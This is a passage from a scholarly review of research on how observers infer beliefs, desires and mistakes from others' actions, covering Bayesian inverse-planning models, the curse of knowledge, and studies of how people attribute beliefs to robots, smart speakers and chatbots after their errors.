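Intimacy runs from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest. Biting from the same burrito is risky because it involves someone else's saliva, which bothers a couple much less than two people who have just met. The exponent γ sets how quickly the discomfort fades as intimacy grows. As in BToM, a softmax rule turns the utilities into action probabilities, and the observer reasons backwards from the action.

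Chen and colleagues ran six preregistered experiments with a total of 1,554 participants. When participants knew the relationship between two people, they took sharing between formal acquaintances as stronger evidence that the pair wanted the food. When they were told how hungry the pair were instead, they took a shared burrito as a sign that the two were close, but a weaker sign if the two were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away. The crackers in Mara's example work the same way, because a cause that could explain an action by itself makes other causes less necessary.

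The model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with the average changes in people's ratings in all three pairs of experiments, including one about sharing beds, earbuds and secrets. A version without discomfort could not explain why the relationship mattered, and a version with only discomfort could not explain why hunger and effort did. The correlations are so high because they were calculated from averages over 16 stories at a time. They are also for a model that Chen and colleagues adjusted, after seeing where their planned version went wrong, to give some of the alternative actions more weight. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may have different ideas about which kinds of sharing are intimate.

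These experiments apply inverse planning to situations much closer to everyday life than those in the food-truck experiments, but they do not test false beliefs. The model treats the two people as a single agent who knows how close they are and what each option involves, so it cannot represent a man who bites into a colleague's burrito because he wrongly thinks they are close friends.

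## How observers choose between a false belief and other explanations of a mistake

Mara's brother has swapped her snacks, so her chocolate is now in box B, and she opens box A. A false belief is only one way an observer could explain this. The table lists six explanations, with further behaviour that would favour each.

| Explanation | Why she opened box A | Further behaviour that would favour it |
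|---|---|---|
| False belief | She thinks the chocolate is there | She goes straight to box A, is surprised by the crackers, and then tries box B |
| Ignorance | She has no idea which box it is in | She hesitates or asks, and the crackers don't surprise her |
| Different desire | She wants crackers | She eats them, and goes back to box A next time |
| Slip | She meant to open box B | She corrects herself at once, perhaps before seeing what is inside |
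| Limited planning or memory | She saw the swap but didn't think of it | A reminder is enough to put her right, and she makes more mistakes when she is busy |
| Lack of ability | She can't get box B open | She tries box B and fails, or asks for help with the lid |

More than one of these explanations can be true. If Mara saw the swap and has since forgotten it, she again believes the chocolate is in box A, and her poor memory explains her false belief. If she remembers the swap but was in too much of a hurry to think of it, she could still say where the chocolate is. An observer could distinguish these cases by asking her, but not by watching her open the box.

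A formal model must also treat ignorance and false belief separately. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) represents an agent's mind as a network. An ignorant agent has no link to the matter, while an agent with a false belief has a link, labelled as a belief, to something that doesn't match the world. The model predicts that observers who overestimate what an agent has been exposed to will attribute beliefs that the agent's history doesn't support. The participants who answered as if the Smurf could see behind his back may have made this kind of mistake.

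### How reliable the agent seems

Suppose, as before, that Mara probably saw the swap, so the observer gives a false belief a prior probability of 0.05. The probability that she prefers chocolate is again 0.8. When Mara is reliable, she acts on her beliefs and desires with a probability of 0.9, but this time she is half asleep and the probability is 0.6. When she doesn't act on them, she opens the other box by a slip.

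| Explanation | Product if she is half asleep | Probability if reliable (0.9) | Probability if half asleep (0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has a false belief, wants chocolate and acts on this | 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.024 | 0.127 | 0.054 |
| She has a false belief, wants crackers and slips | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| She knows about the swap, wants crackers and acts on this | 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.114 | 0.602 | 0.256 |
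| She knows about the swap, wants chocolate and slips | 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.304 | 0.268 | 0.682 |

The probability that she knew about the swap but slipped rises from about 0.27 to 0.68, while the probability of a false belief falls from about 0.13 to 0.06. The observer has learned nothing new about what she saw or what she likes. Whether the observer attributes a false belief therefore depends on how reliable they think the agent's reasoning is.

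A belief explains an action only if the agent acted on it. If Mara is reliable, she is about 2.8 times as likely to open box A when she has a false belief as when she knows about the swap. If she is half-asleep, the ratio is only about 1.3, so her action is weak evidence of what she believes. If she chose at random, her action would be no evidence of her belief, and the observer would have to rely on other evidence, such as where she was during the swap.

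### Temptation, ignorance and false belief

Assuming a fixed probability of slipping means treating mistakes as random, but people's mistakes often have a pattern. For example, someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit. An observer who assumes that people choose what they value, apart from random errors, will wrongly conclude that this person doesn't want to quit.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) modelled agents who may have inaccurate beliefs and may also give in to temptation. The temptation comes from hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward *d* days away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, where *k* sets how impatient the agent is. If *k* is 1, the agent prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. On day 30, it changes its mind and takes the $100.

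Alice, one of these agents, sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a donut shop on the way. She didn't foresee that she would be tempted. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop. If there is a closed noodle shop on Beth's route, however, she may instead have taken the detour because she wanted noodles and falsely believed that the shop was open, then settled for the café.

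Evans and colleagues asked people to explain these paths. In one experiment, 120 participants knew that the agent had accurate information about the restaurants and had already seen it choose the café twice. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 participants who did not know what the agent knew or liked wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs, ignorance and preferences more than temptation, and the model also assigned temptation a lower probability. So when people knew that the agent was well informed, they favored explanations other than false belief or ignorance.

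In a third experiment, 50 participants saw an agent go to the donut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought it did. The margin of error was seven percentage points, so this isn't a clear majority. But if participants had only counted visits, nearly all would have chosen the donut shop.

The model handles ignorance less well than false belief. It counts an agent as not knowing that a shop is open if the agent assigns this a probability below 0.15, which is closer to believing that the shop is closed than to having no belief about it. A person who has never heard of the shop doesn't assign any probability to its being open.

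### Agents who don't plan far enough ahead

The softmax agent in Bayesian theory of mind (BToM) works out where every action will lead and then sometimes chooses a worse action. People more often make mistakes because they don't think that far ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that can examine only a limited number of possible situations before it acts. It examines promising situations first, though with some randomness, and heads for the last one it picked. When it arrives, or when something unexpected happens, it plans again.

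An agent that doesn't plan fully before acting can make its own goal unreachable. In one maze, each key opens only one door. A player who wants the blue gem uses his first key on the nearest door, not realising that he needed to collect two more keys first, and can no longer reach the gem. An observer can still tell that he wanted it. In a pilot study, the inferences of a model whose agent plans in this limited way correlated at 0.89 with participants' average judgments of players' goals, compared with 0.51 for a model whose agent plans fully and then acts with some noise. The study had only eight participants, too few to settle much.

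In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) ran larger experiments and added two other kinds of mistake. Their agent can slip or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. In a game where the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word, it may aim for "paer" when it wants "pear". Participants recognised that the word was "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the stack. The noisy full planner rated "reap" more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

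The model correlated with people's judgments of goals at 0.87 in the maze (18 participants) and 0.86 in the word game (27 participants), higher than any version that left out one kind of mistake. But simpler models did slightly better on paths where the only mistakes were slips, and the noisy full planner did well on planning mistakes in the word game, probably because the agent needed only a move or two to undo them.

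Observers can use how long a mistake lasts to judge what caused it. If someone takes one step out of the house and turns back for her keys, an observer may think that she just set off too soon. If she walks all the way to the bus stop before turning back, she more likely failed to plan.

After some of the animations, Alanqary and colleagues also asked whether the agent had made a mistake, and if so, what kind. Participants noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% in the word game, and never reported one that wasn't there. But they correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. People can apparently work out what an agent was trying to do even when they can't say what went wrong.

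These experiments also don't show how people choose between poor planning and a false belief, because in the model the agent knows the layout as well as the observer does. The two explanations also overlap in everyday speech, where it would be natural to say that the player who wasted his key "thought one key was enough". Dennett's ideal agent believes everything that its beliefs imply, so it would have known that one key wasn't enough. The player knew the facts that implied this but never drew the conclusion. He had a false belief if he would have said "one is enough" when asked, but if he would have stopped and counted the doors, he just hadn't thought about it.

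Assuming that an agent's planning is limited may also matter more as tasks become harder. *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations* (2018) compared a bounded model with full inverse planning in a task where agents made items and could reach the same goal in many ways. The bounded model matched people's inferences better, and full inverse planning got steadily worse at matching them as the task got more complex.

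### Agents who leave things out

People also simplify the situation they are planning for. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, describe someone who pulls a coffee table across a room and backs into the sofa. She planned with a picture of the room that included the table but not the sofa. Ho and colleagues call such a picture a construal, and define its value as

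VOR(*c*) = *U*(π*c*) − *C*(*c*).

Here π*c* is the plan that would be best if the situation were exactly as construal *c* represents it, *U*(π*c*) is how well that plan works in the real situation, and *C*(*c*) is the number of things the construal includes. A sensible planner leaves out of the construal whatever makes no difference to the plan.

In a test of this, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each, then rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They reported more awareness of obstacles that the model's planner would include. Another 78 people took a recall test using mazes where some obstacles were far from the best route but important for choosing it. The model also predicted what they remembered.

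All of these participants were planning for themselves, so the experiments don't show whether observers expect others to simplify, though they do give observers a good reason to. The woman who hit the sofa acted as if the way were clear, but she didn't believe it was, because if asked she would have said that there was a sofa behind her.

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) calls the observer's side of this problem inverse construal. An observer who wants to know what a person values should consider that the person may have planned with a simplified picture of the task. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) worked out an example with simulated drivers in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. A driver who crosses a patch of ice may not mind the risk of skidding, or may have paid no attention to the ice.

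Their program used 125 drives from each of 1,000 simulated drivers to estimate what that driver tended to ignore. Its estimates were good for traffic cones but less good for parked cars. Hitting a parked car is so serious that even drivers with a tendency to ignore parked cars usually took account of them, so their behaviour was weak evidence of that tendency. A human observer would face the same difficulty, though the experiments did not include any human observers.

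### What kind of mind the agent has

Most of these models fix in advance how the agent thinks. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) does this too, even though it uses a language model to write a new description of the agent for each scene. What the agent sees and wants can change from one description to the next, but in all of them the agent's beliefs fit what it has seen and it acts efficiently.

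Real observers meet babies, dogs and drunks. Burger and Jara-Ettinger, in *Mental inference*, proposed that people infer what kind of mind an agent has in the same way that they infer what it believes. Each kind of mind is a different model of how behaviour comes about. In general form, the probability of a mind of kind *M*, given the agent's actions *A*, is

Pr(*M* | *A*) ∝ Pr(*A* | *M*) × Pr(*M*),

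where Pr(*A* | *M*) takes into account all the beliefs and desires that a mind of that kind might have.

Suppose an observer thinks Mara saw the swap but doesn't know whether she is reliable or half asleep, and gives each a probability of 0.5. When she opens box A, the products add up to 0.446 for a half-asleep Mara and 0.284 for a reliable one, so the probability that she is half asleep rises to 0.446/(0.446 + 0.284), or about 0.61. The probability that she has a false belief, allowing for both possibilities, is about 0.09. If she makes more odd choices, the observer will become surer that she is half asleep, and each choice will then be weaker evidence of what she believes.

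Burger and Jara-Ettinger tested their model with short videos in the style of a 1944 film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which simple shapes move as if they were chasing and hiding from each other. After a few seconds, participants could accurately infer what the agent was able to represent. Such inferences can rule out some explanations of a mistake. For example, an agent that can't remember where things are can't go to the wrong box because of a false memory. But the experiment was simple, and the researchers could tell which answers were accurate because they had chosen the agents' capacities themselves. They couldn't check answers about a dog in this way.

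### Explaining by reasons and by causes

The psychologist Bertram Malle has argued since the 1990s that the form of explanation people give for a behaviour depends mainly on whether they think it was intentional. In a study with Joshua Knobe, he found that people call an action intentional if the agent wanted an outcome, believed the action would lead to it, intended to act, was aware of acting, and had the necessary skill.

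People explain unintentional behaviour by causes, such as tiredness. They usually explain intentional behaviour by reasons, the considerations the agent had in mind when deciding to act. They can also cite the background to those reasons, which Malle calls their causal history, or whatever allowed the action to succeed. If Mara opened box A by a slip, "she was half asleep" gives the cause. If she opened it because of a false belief, she did so intentionally, and "she thought the chocolate was there" gives her reason. "She never listens when her brother tells her things" would be a causal history, because it explains why she had that belief but was not something she considered.

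Malle's coding scheme sorts reasons into beliefs, desires and valuings (such as liking something), and records whether the speaker uses a mental verb. "Because she thought the chocolate was in box A" and "because the chocolate was in box A" both give a belief as the reason, but only the first has a verb that marks the belief as hers. An observer who knows about the swap would be saying something false if they left the verb out.

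In 2007, Malle, Knobe and Sarah Nelson reported three differences between how people explain their own actions and how they explain other people's. People explaining their own actions gave more reasons and fewer causal histories. Their reasons were more often beliefs rather than desires, and they more often left out the mental verb. The difference in belief reasons makes sense if an action shows what someone wants more clearly than what they believe, as the food-truck experiments suggested. Sorting explanations by Malle's scheme revealed differences that an older comparison between situation and character had missed. In 2006, Malle pooled 173 studies and found almost no support for psychologists' long-held view that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by their character.

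Even when an observer decides to cite a belief, there are many to choose from. A player walks to box 1 to look for a blue key. He may believe both that the key is in box 1 and that box 2, which he has already opened, is empty. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, had 41 people watch such players, many of whom had false beliefs, and rank three statements about what each player believed. The model scored every statement on three qualities:

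- accuracy, or how probable it is that the player has the belief
- informativity, or how much the statement would tell a listener who hadn't drawn any conclusions from the player's actions
- causal relevance, which depends on whether the player would have acted differently without the belief, and whether he would have acted as he did with it

Causal relevance alone correlated with people's rankings at 0.81. Accuracy alone correlated at 0.36, informativity alone at 0.43, and the two combined at 0.68. Adding both to causal relevance raised the correlation only to 0.82.

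This result comes partly from the study's design. Ying and colleagues chose statements that were all plausible, so accuracy had little chance to matter. They also told participants to consider which statements felt most natural to say on seeing the player's actions, which probably drew attention to beliefs that caused those actions. Still, the result helps explain why false beliefs are so prominent in explanations of failure. Mara has many true beliefs about her kitchen, but she would have gone to box B if she hadn't wrongly thought the chocolate was in box A.

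### When observers project their own knowledge

To use any of these explanations well, an observer has to keep their own knowledge separate from the agent's. Adults find this harder than their success on the Sally–Anne task suggests. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes a 2007 study in which Susan Birch and Paul Bloom tested adults with a story about a girl named Vicki. She puts her violin in a blue container and leaves, and someone moves it to one of three other containers. Some participants learned that the violin was now in the red container, while others learned only that it had been moved to another container. Both groups then estimated how likely Vicki was to look in each container first.

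Vicki knows nothing about the move in either case, so the answers should be the same. But participants who knew that the violin was in the red container thought she was less likely to look in the blue one. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. Birch and Bloom found it only when participants could think of a reason for Vicki to look in the red container, for example because it now stood where the blue one had been.

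The true effect is probably much smaller than the original study reported. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) reports seven experiments with large samples, which found an effect in the same direction but less than half the size. If that estimate is right, the original study had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect. Studies with so little chance of detecting an effect tend to exaggerate it when they do, because only an unusually large result reaches statistical significance. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that psychologists may need to reconsider how much the effect matters in everyday life.

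Boaz Keysar and his colleagues found larger errors when people had to act on what someone else knew. In a 2003 experiment, a participant and a "director" sat on opposite sides of a set of shelves, and the director asked the participant to move things. The participant had hidden a roll of tape in a bag, so the director couldn't know what was in it. When the director asked for "the tape", meaning a cassette that both could see, most participants reached for the bag at least once.

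Keysar concluded that adults have a theory of mind but don't reliably use it. That may be too strong, because a hidden object can attract attention just by fitting the director's words. In 2008, Daphna Heller and colleagues used instructions that didn't favour a hidden object in this way, and found that before the instruction ended, listeners were already taking account of what the speaker could see. An earlier comparison by Nicholas Epley, Carey Morewedge and Keysar suggests how both results could be true. Children and adults were equally quick to look at an object that only they could see, but adults corrected themselves faster.

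If adults need to correct themselves, children's mistakes about Maxi and Sally could be a stronger form of the same bias. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports that younger children passed a false-belief task as often as older ones when they didn't have to set aside their own knowledge. This is hard to reconcile with the 2001 meta-analysis, in which removing the object helped children of all ages about equally.

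In all these experiments, people predicted an action or followed an instruction, whereas an observer who explains a mistake has already seen it. Seeing the mistake may partly protect the observer from the effects of projecting their own knowledge onto the agent. Suppose Mara is reliable and probably missed the swap, so a false belief should have a prior probability of 0.9. An observer who projects might set it at 0.6. Seeing her open box A raises that to about 0.81, compared with 0.96 for an observer without the bias. Projection does more harm when the observer assumes without question that she knows about the swap. They will then conclude that she wanted crackers or wasn't paying attention, and won't think to tell her about the swap.

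## How people attribute beliefs to robots and chatbots, 2018–2026

An observer who watches Mara knows roughly what she can see and hear, because people's senses are similar. Robots' senses vary far more. One robot may have a camera that works in the dark, and another may have large eyes that are only decoration. An agent's beliefs depend on what it has perceived, so an observer who doesn't know what a robot can sense may get its beliefs wrong even if they reason well about beliefs. Sam Thellman and Tom Ziemke call this the perceptual belief problem. Bayesian theory of mind (BToM) assumes that the observer knows what the agent can see from where it stands, but with a robot, the observer has to estimate this too.

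### What people think a robot can see

Thellman and Ziemke (2020), in *Do You See what I See?*, ran four experiments with a total of 155 adults. Participants watched videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot, facing two baskets, with a ball in the left one. An experimenter drew a curtain in front of the robot and silently moved the ball to the right basket. Someone then asked Pepper where the ball was, and an eye tracker recorded which of Pepper's arms participants looked at before the robot pointed. A look at the left arm suggested that the participant expected Pepper to point to the old location, and therefore thought it had not seen the move.

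Thirty participants saw a blackout curtain, and 11 of the 13 who looked at either arm looked towards the old location. Another 30 saw a clear shower curtain, and only 4 of the 10 who looked at either arm looked towards the old location, which is close to what guessing would produce. A person can see through a clear curtain, so if participants had treated Pepper as a person, nearly all ten should have looked towards the new location. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that participants were unsure what Pepper could see, but acknowledge that ten looks are too few to rule out a moderate tendency in either direction.

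This problem affects all four experiments. On average, only 38% of participants in a test trial looked at either arm in time, and nobody knows what the rest expected. Adults watching Southgate's films also often failed to look where someone was about to act, so participants who didn't look may still have had an expectation.

In the experiment on hearing, the containers had noisy lids, so a person behind the blackout curtain could have followed the ball by ear. The text reports that all eight usable looks went to the left arm, on the side where the ball had been. By the paper's own logic, these participants thought Pepper had not heard the ball move. Yet the paper concludes that they thought Pepper had heard it, and uses this result to argue that people have strong human-centred assumptions about robots. Either the reported direction or the conclusion must be wrong, so the experiment is not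 good evidence for either view.

Participants who had seen a curtain could also learn over five trials in all that Pepper's abilities were the opposite of a person's. Behind the blackout curtain it always pointed to the right place, and behind the clear one it never did. The share of looks that were correct rose from 26% in the first trial to 64% in the second, and was 73%, 75% and 69% in the last three. Most of the improvement came after participants had seen the robot answer once.

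Thellman and Ziemke describe this as "tuning in" to the robot's perception. But participants could have done just as well by learning that Pepper always points to the ball, or always to the wrong basket, without thinking about what it sees. Bennett's advice to vary the evidence would help distinguish these explanations. If the experimenter turned Pepper to face a wall, participants who had learned that it can see through cloth would have to reconsider where it would point, but those who had learned only a rule about pointing would not.

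In the last experiment, 32 participants read a statement about the robot's abilities before each of three trials, and 33 did not. The informed group made 24 correct looks out of 38 (63%) and the other group made 16 out of 36 (44%), a difference that is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.106). The paper concludes that telling people what a robot can perceive may be of limited use. That seems too pessimistic, because the informed group did better by 42 percentage points (*p* = 0.020) in the blackout trial, where the statement said that the robot could see through things people can't. With so few looks, the overall result is also consistent with either a useful effect or none.

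### Explaining what a robot did

People seem to use the same kinds of explanation for a robot's behaviour as for a person's. Thellman and de Graaf draw this conclusion in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, based on a 2019 study by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle and earlier work by Thellman. Malle's scheme for sorting explanations into reasons and causes therefore applies to robots too. If a delivery robot stops outside the wrong office, "it thought this was room 12" gives a reason and "its battery ran out" gives a cause.

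De Graaf and Malle have proposed that robots should explain what they do on purpose by citing beliefs and desires, and what happens to them by accident by citing causes. Thellman and de Graaf report that people prefer explanations of this kind to an account of the algorithm. They also point out some difficulties. A person who asks why a robot stopped outside room 12 often wants to know why it didn't go on to room 14, and the robot would have to recognise that. It would also have to describe objects in ways that people can recognise, although its sensors may pick out quite different features.

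Using the language of belief doesn't commit a speaker to much, as the example of Donald Duck showed. A prediction can be more revealing. In *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024) used predictions to study whether people attribute second-order beliefs to a robot, meaning beliefs about what someone else thinks or intends. Their 155 online participants watched a person distract a humanoid robot and move a ball between two cups while the robot wasn't looking. A robot that realised it was being tricked might work out that the ball had moved. Nineteen per cent of participants predicted that the robot would find the ball, and the researchers took this as a sign that they implicitly attributed such a belief to it.

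That inference is uncertain. With only two cups, a participant who was guessing had an even chance of choosing the correct one, so if just under 40% of participants guessed, that could account for the whole 19%. Others may have thought that the robot could hear the ball or had a second camera. Still, in a later game about dividing resources, participants who had made the prediction were less willing to accept unfair offers from a virtual version of the robot. The prediction had no effect on how they rated the robot's ability to reason about other minds when asked directly.

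Another part of the study found the reverse. Participants who saw the robot find the ball rated its reasoning differently but did not play the game differently. If this result holds up, a questionnaire about a robot's mind and a measure of how people behave towards it can give different results for the same participants.

### Two smart speakers and one favourite song

*Theory of AI Mind* (Dietz, Outa and colleagues, 2023) presents a false-belief task for conversational devices. The task is based on the fact that two smart speakers in the same house may share an account and have access to the same stored information, whereas telling one person something doesn't inform another.

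In his home office, a man called Scotty tells Paisia that his favourite song is "The Wheels on the Bus". He then goes to the dining room and tells a second Paisia that his favourite is "The Itsy Bitsy Spider". Back in the office, he asks the first Paisia to play his favourite song. The script is the same in two versions, one where both Paisias are women and one where both are smart speakers with the same voice but different shapes and colours. A woman who has heard only about the bus song should play it, because her belief about Scotty's favourite is out of date, but a speaker connected to the other one should play the spider song.

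The 57 adults answered as the researchers had expected. Most who watched the women chose the first song, and most who watched the speakers chose the second. Owning several smart speakers made no detectable difference, so people may have learned in other ways how such devices work.

The 131 children, aged three to eight, did not clearly distinguish between the two versions. From about age five, they expected a speaker to go on playing the song it had heard about, as they did with a woman. Their answers about the women correlated at 0.66 with their scores on ordinary false-belief stories, which is good evidence that the task drew on the same understanding. Among the oldest children, those with connected speakers at home seemed to be starting to answer differently, but the statistical test did not confirm this.

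The children's mistake was therefore reasonable. They applied what they knew about agents to a device that stores information differently, and nobody had told them that the speakers were connected. The adults' answers are harder to interpret, because adults would choose the spider song whether they thought the two speakers shared one belief about Scotty or only that both looked up the same entry in a database. The experiment shows that adults keep track of what information a device has. They must do this to attribute a false belief to the device, but they can also do it without attributing one.

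### What people conclude from a chatbot's mistakes

Users attributing beliefs to a chatbot built on a language model face a problem similar to the one they face with a robot whose senses they don't know. Dennett's rule for attributing beliefs starts from what the agent has experienced, but no user knows what was in the billions of sentences the model was trained on. Users have to judge what the chatbot believes from what it gets right and wrong.

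What people expect from a chatbot after it makes an error could show how they explain the error. Suppose a chatbot says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A user who thinks it has a false belief should expect related mistakes, such as placing the Australian parliament in Sydney, but need not doubt what it says about France. A user who thinks it is bad at geography should also expect mistakes about France. A user who thinks it made a slip should expect the right answer next time. Researchers have mostly measured, more broadly, how an error on one question changes people's expectations of success on another.

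Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked them for a new estimate about the first question. They did not name the model. The questions came from 79 test tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and moral philosophy, and people gave 18,972 pairs of estimates.

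For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. BERT's predictions for all kinds of pairs suggest that people revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, with average predicted chances of 0.46 and 0.32. In one example, a right answer to a simple question about colour did little to raise people's confidence that the model they were judging could answer a chemistry question, but a wrong answer was likely to lower it.

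People's expectations of a model matter because they determine what people use it for. For example, one model might do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. The second model is more capable, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics and then get more wrong answers than they would from the first.

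To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's confidence matched performance. For each question the score is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the user's confidence that it will. The number α sets how much wrong answers matter. A user with α = 1 should rely on the model when at least 50% confident, and a user with α = 99 only when at least 99% confident. After scaling to lie between zero and one, GPT-4's score was the highest of eight models at the 50% level (0.569) and the lowest at the 99% level (0.379).

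The paper concludes that more capable models can create false confidence when mistakes are costly. The evidence for ranking the models this way is weak. When α is 99, the best score was only 0.392, and each score came from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so chance could easily account for the differences between models. The confidence figures also came from BERT's predictions, not directly from people. The similarity of the scores is more striking. At this setting, the score mostly measures how much users doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. Scores just under 0.4 mean that the simulated users gave every model roughly a 60% chance of answering those questions correctly.

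#### Easy for people, hard for a machine

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for such misjudgments. They propose that people assume a task that is hard for humans is also hard for AI, which they call human projection. In their model, the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for AI is

λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI,

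where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (complete projection). The person then uses each success or failure to judge the AI's general ability, as an examiner might judge a student's.

Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 70% and 10%. (These numbers are invented.) An observer doesn't know which student is at the desk and gives each a probability of 0.5. After one answer, the probabilities are:

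| What the observer sees | Probability that it is the strong student |
|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 0.86 |
| Solves an easy problem | 0.58 |
| Fails a hard problem | 0.31 |
| Fails an easy problem | 0.14 |

When judging a student's ability, it is sensible to treat failing an easy problem as the worst sign and solving a hard one as the best. But if an AI system fails easy and hard problems equally often, an observer learns nothing extra about its ability from the difficulty of a problem it fails.

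ChatGPT 3.5 seemed to be such a system when the researchers tested it in August 2023. They gave it 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, and measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success was almost unrelated to how hard people found a problem.

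However, participants expected both ChatGPT and people to do worse on problems that humans find harder. Expected success fell about half as steeply with difficulty among the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers (a slope of −0.32) as among the 222 who predicted a randomly chosen person's (−0.65). Participants then saw the result on another problem. As the model predicts, a failure lowered their confidence more if that problem was easy, and a success raised it more if the problem was hard.

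This projection can lead to bad decisions even after a lot of feedback. In another experiment, participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw each result. People were better at the easy problems (78% correct, against 66% for the AI), and the AI was much better at the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 34% of participants ended up using it for everything. When the researchers called it a "black box" and removed the human touches, only 15% did. Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

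#### Mistakes a person might make

The paper's experiment most relevant to false beliefs used real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. When a parent asks which car seat to buy, explaining where in the car to install one is useless, but it is a more reasonable misunderstanding than recommending a brand of baby food. Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real answers that differed in this way but that parents had rated as equally useless. They showed 451 current or expecting parents the reasonable mistakes and 454 others the unreasonable ones.

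Unreasonable mistakes reduced people's estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over one to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the first group and about 15 (3.3%) in the second went on to use the chatbot, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

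One possible explanation is that a reasonable mistake lets the observer attribute a particular false belief. The observer can explain the answer about installation by saying "It thought I was asking about fitting the seat", and can still assume that the chatbot knows about car seats. No similar belief explains the answer about baby food, so the observer concludes that something more general is wrong. This is the pattern one would expect from Dennett's requirement that a false belief have an intelligible history. But participants rated the chatbot's performance and their trust in it, and did not say what they thought it had misunderstood. They may have judged only how far each answer was from a useful one.

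#### Later experiments

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected to find the same effect with a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Their 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. The researchers arranged for it to fail one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

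More failures led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams, where they averaged 23 cents, and failures on hard ones, where they averaged 25. But on a questionnaire, participants expected AI to be significantly less useful after the tool failed on easy diagrams than after it failed on hard ones.

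This result does not refute Dreyfuss and Raux, because the experiments differ in several ways. Participants in the diagram study saw ten results in order of difficulty and then a summary, so they could easily notice a pattern and may not have needed to guess from what people find hard. The study was also designed to detect differences of about five cents, so it could have missed a smaller effect. Still, the result suggests that people care less about whether a tool fails like a person when they can see where it fails. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a calculator, which is quite unlike a person but doesn't surprise anyone.

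People also project their own preferences. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked participants to make economic choices involving risk, waiting and generosity, and then to predict what the language model GPT-4o would choose for a human user. The researchers describe a person's prediction as

ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + *r* × bias,

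where the bias is the gap between what GPT-4o actually chooses and the average human choice. Someone who predicted perfectly would have ρ = 0 and *r* = 1. Participants departed from this in both respects. In every problem, their average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's, and each person's predictions leaned towards what that person had chosen. People who had used AI more were no more accurate.

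Participants leaned towards their own choices about as much when they predicted what other people would do. But their predictions about people were much more accurate, so projection leads to larger errors when the agent is unlike the observer. These participants projected what they wanted, rather than what they knew, as in the curse of knowledge. An observer who projects their own preferences onto a chatbot may explain its odd choice by a false belief, when a different "preference" would explain it just as well.

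The models in these studies are old by the standards of October 2026. Vafa and colleagues tested Llama-2, GPT-4 and other models of that period, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The models' age matters more for whether people's expectations are wrong than for how people form them. If a newer model makes more errors on the problems that people find harder, someone who expects that pattern will predict its performance well. The diagram experiment is more recent, but the researchers controlled the failures themselves, so it can't show how newer models fail.

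### What people say when a chatbot is wrong

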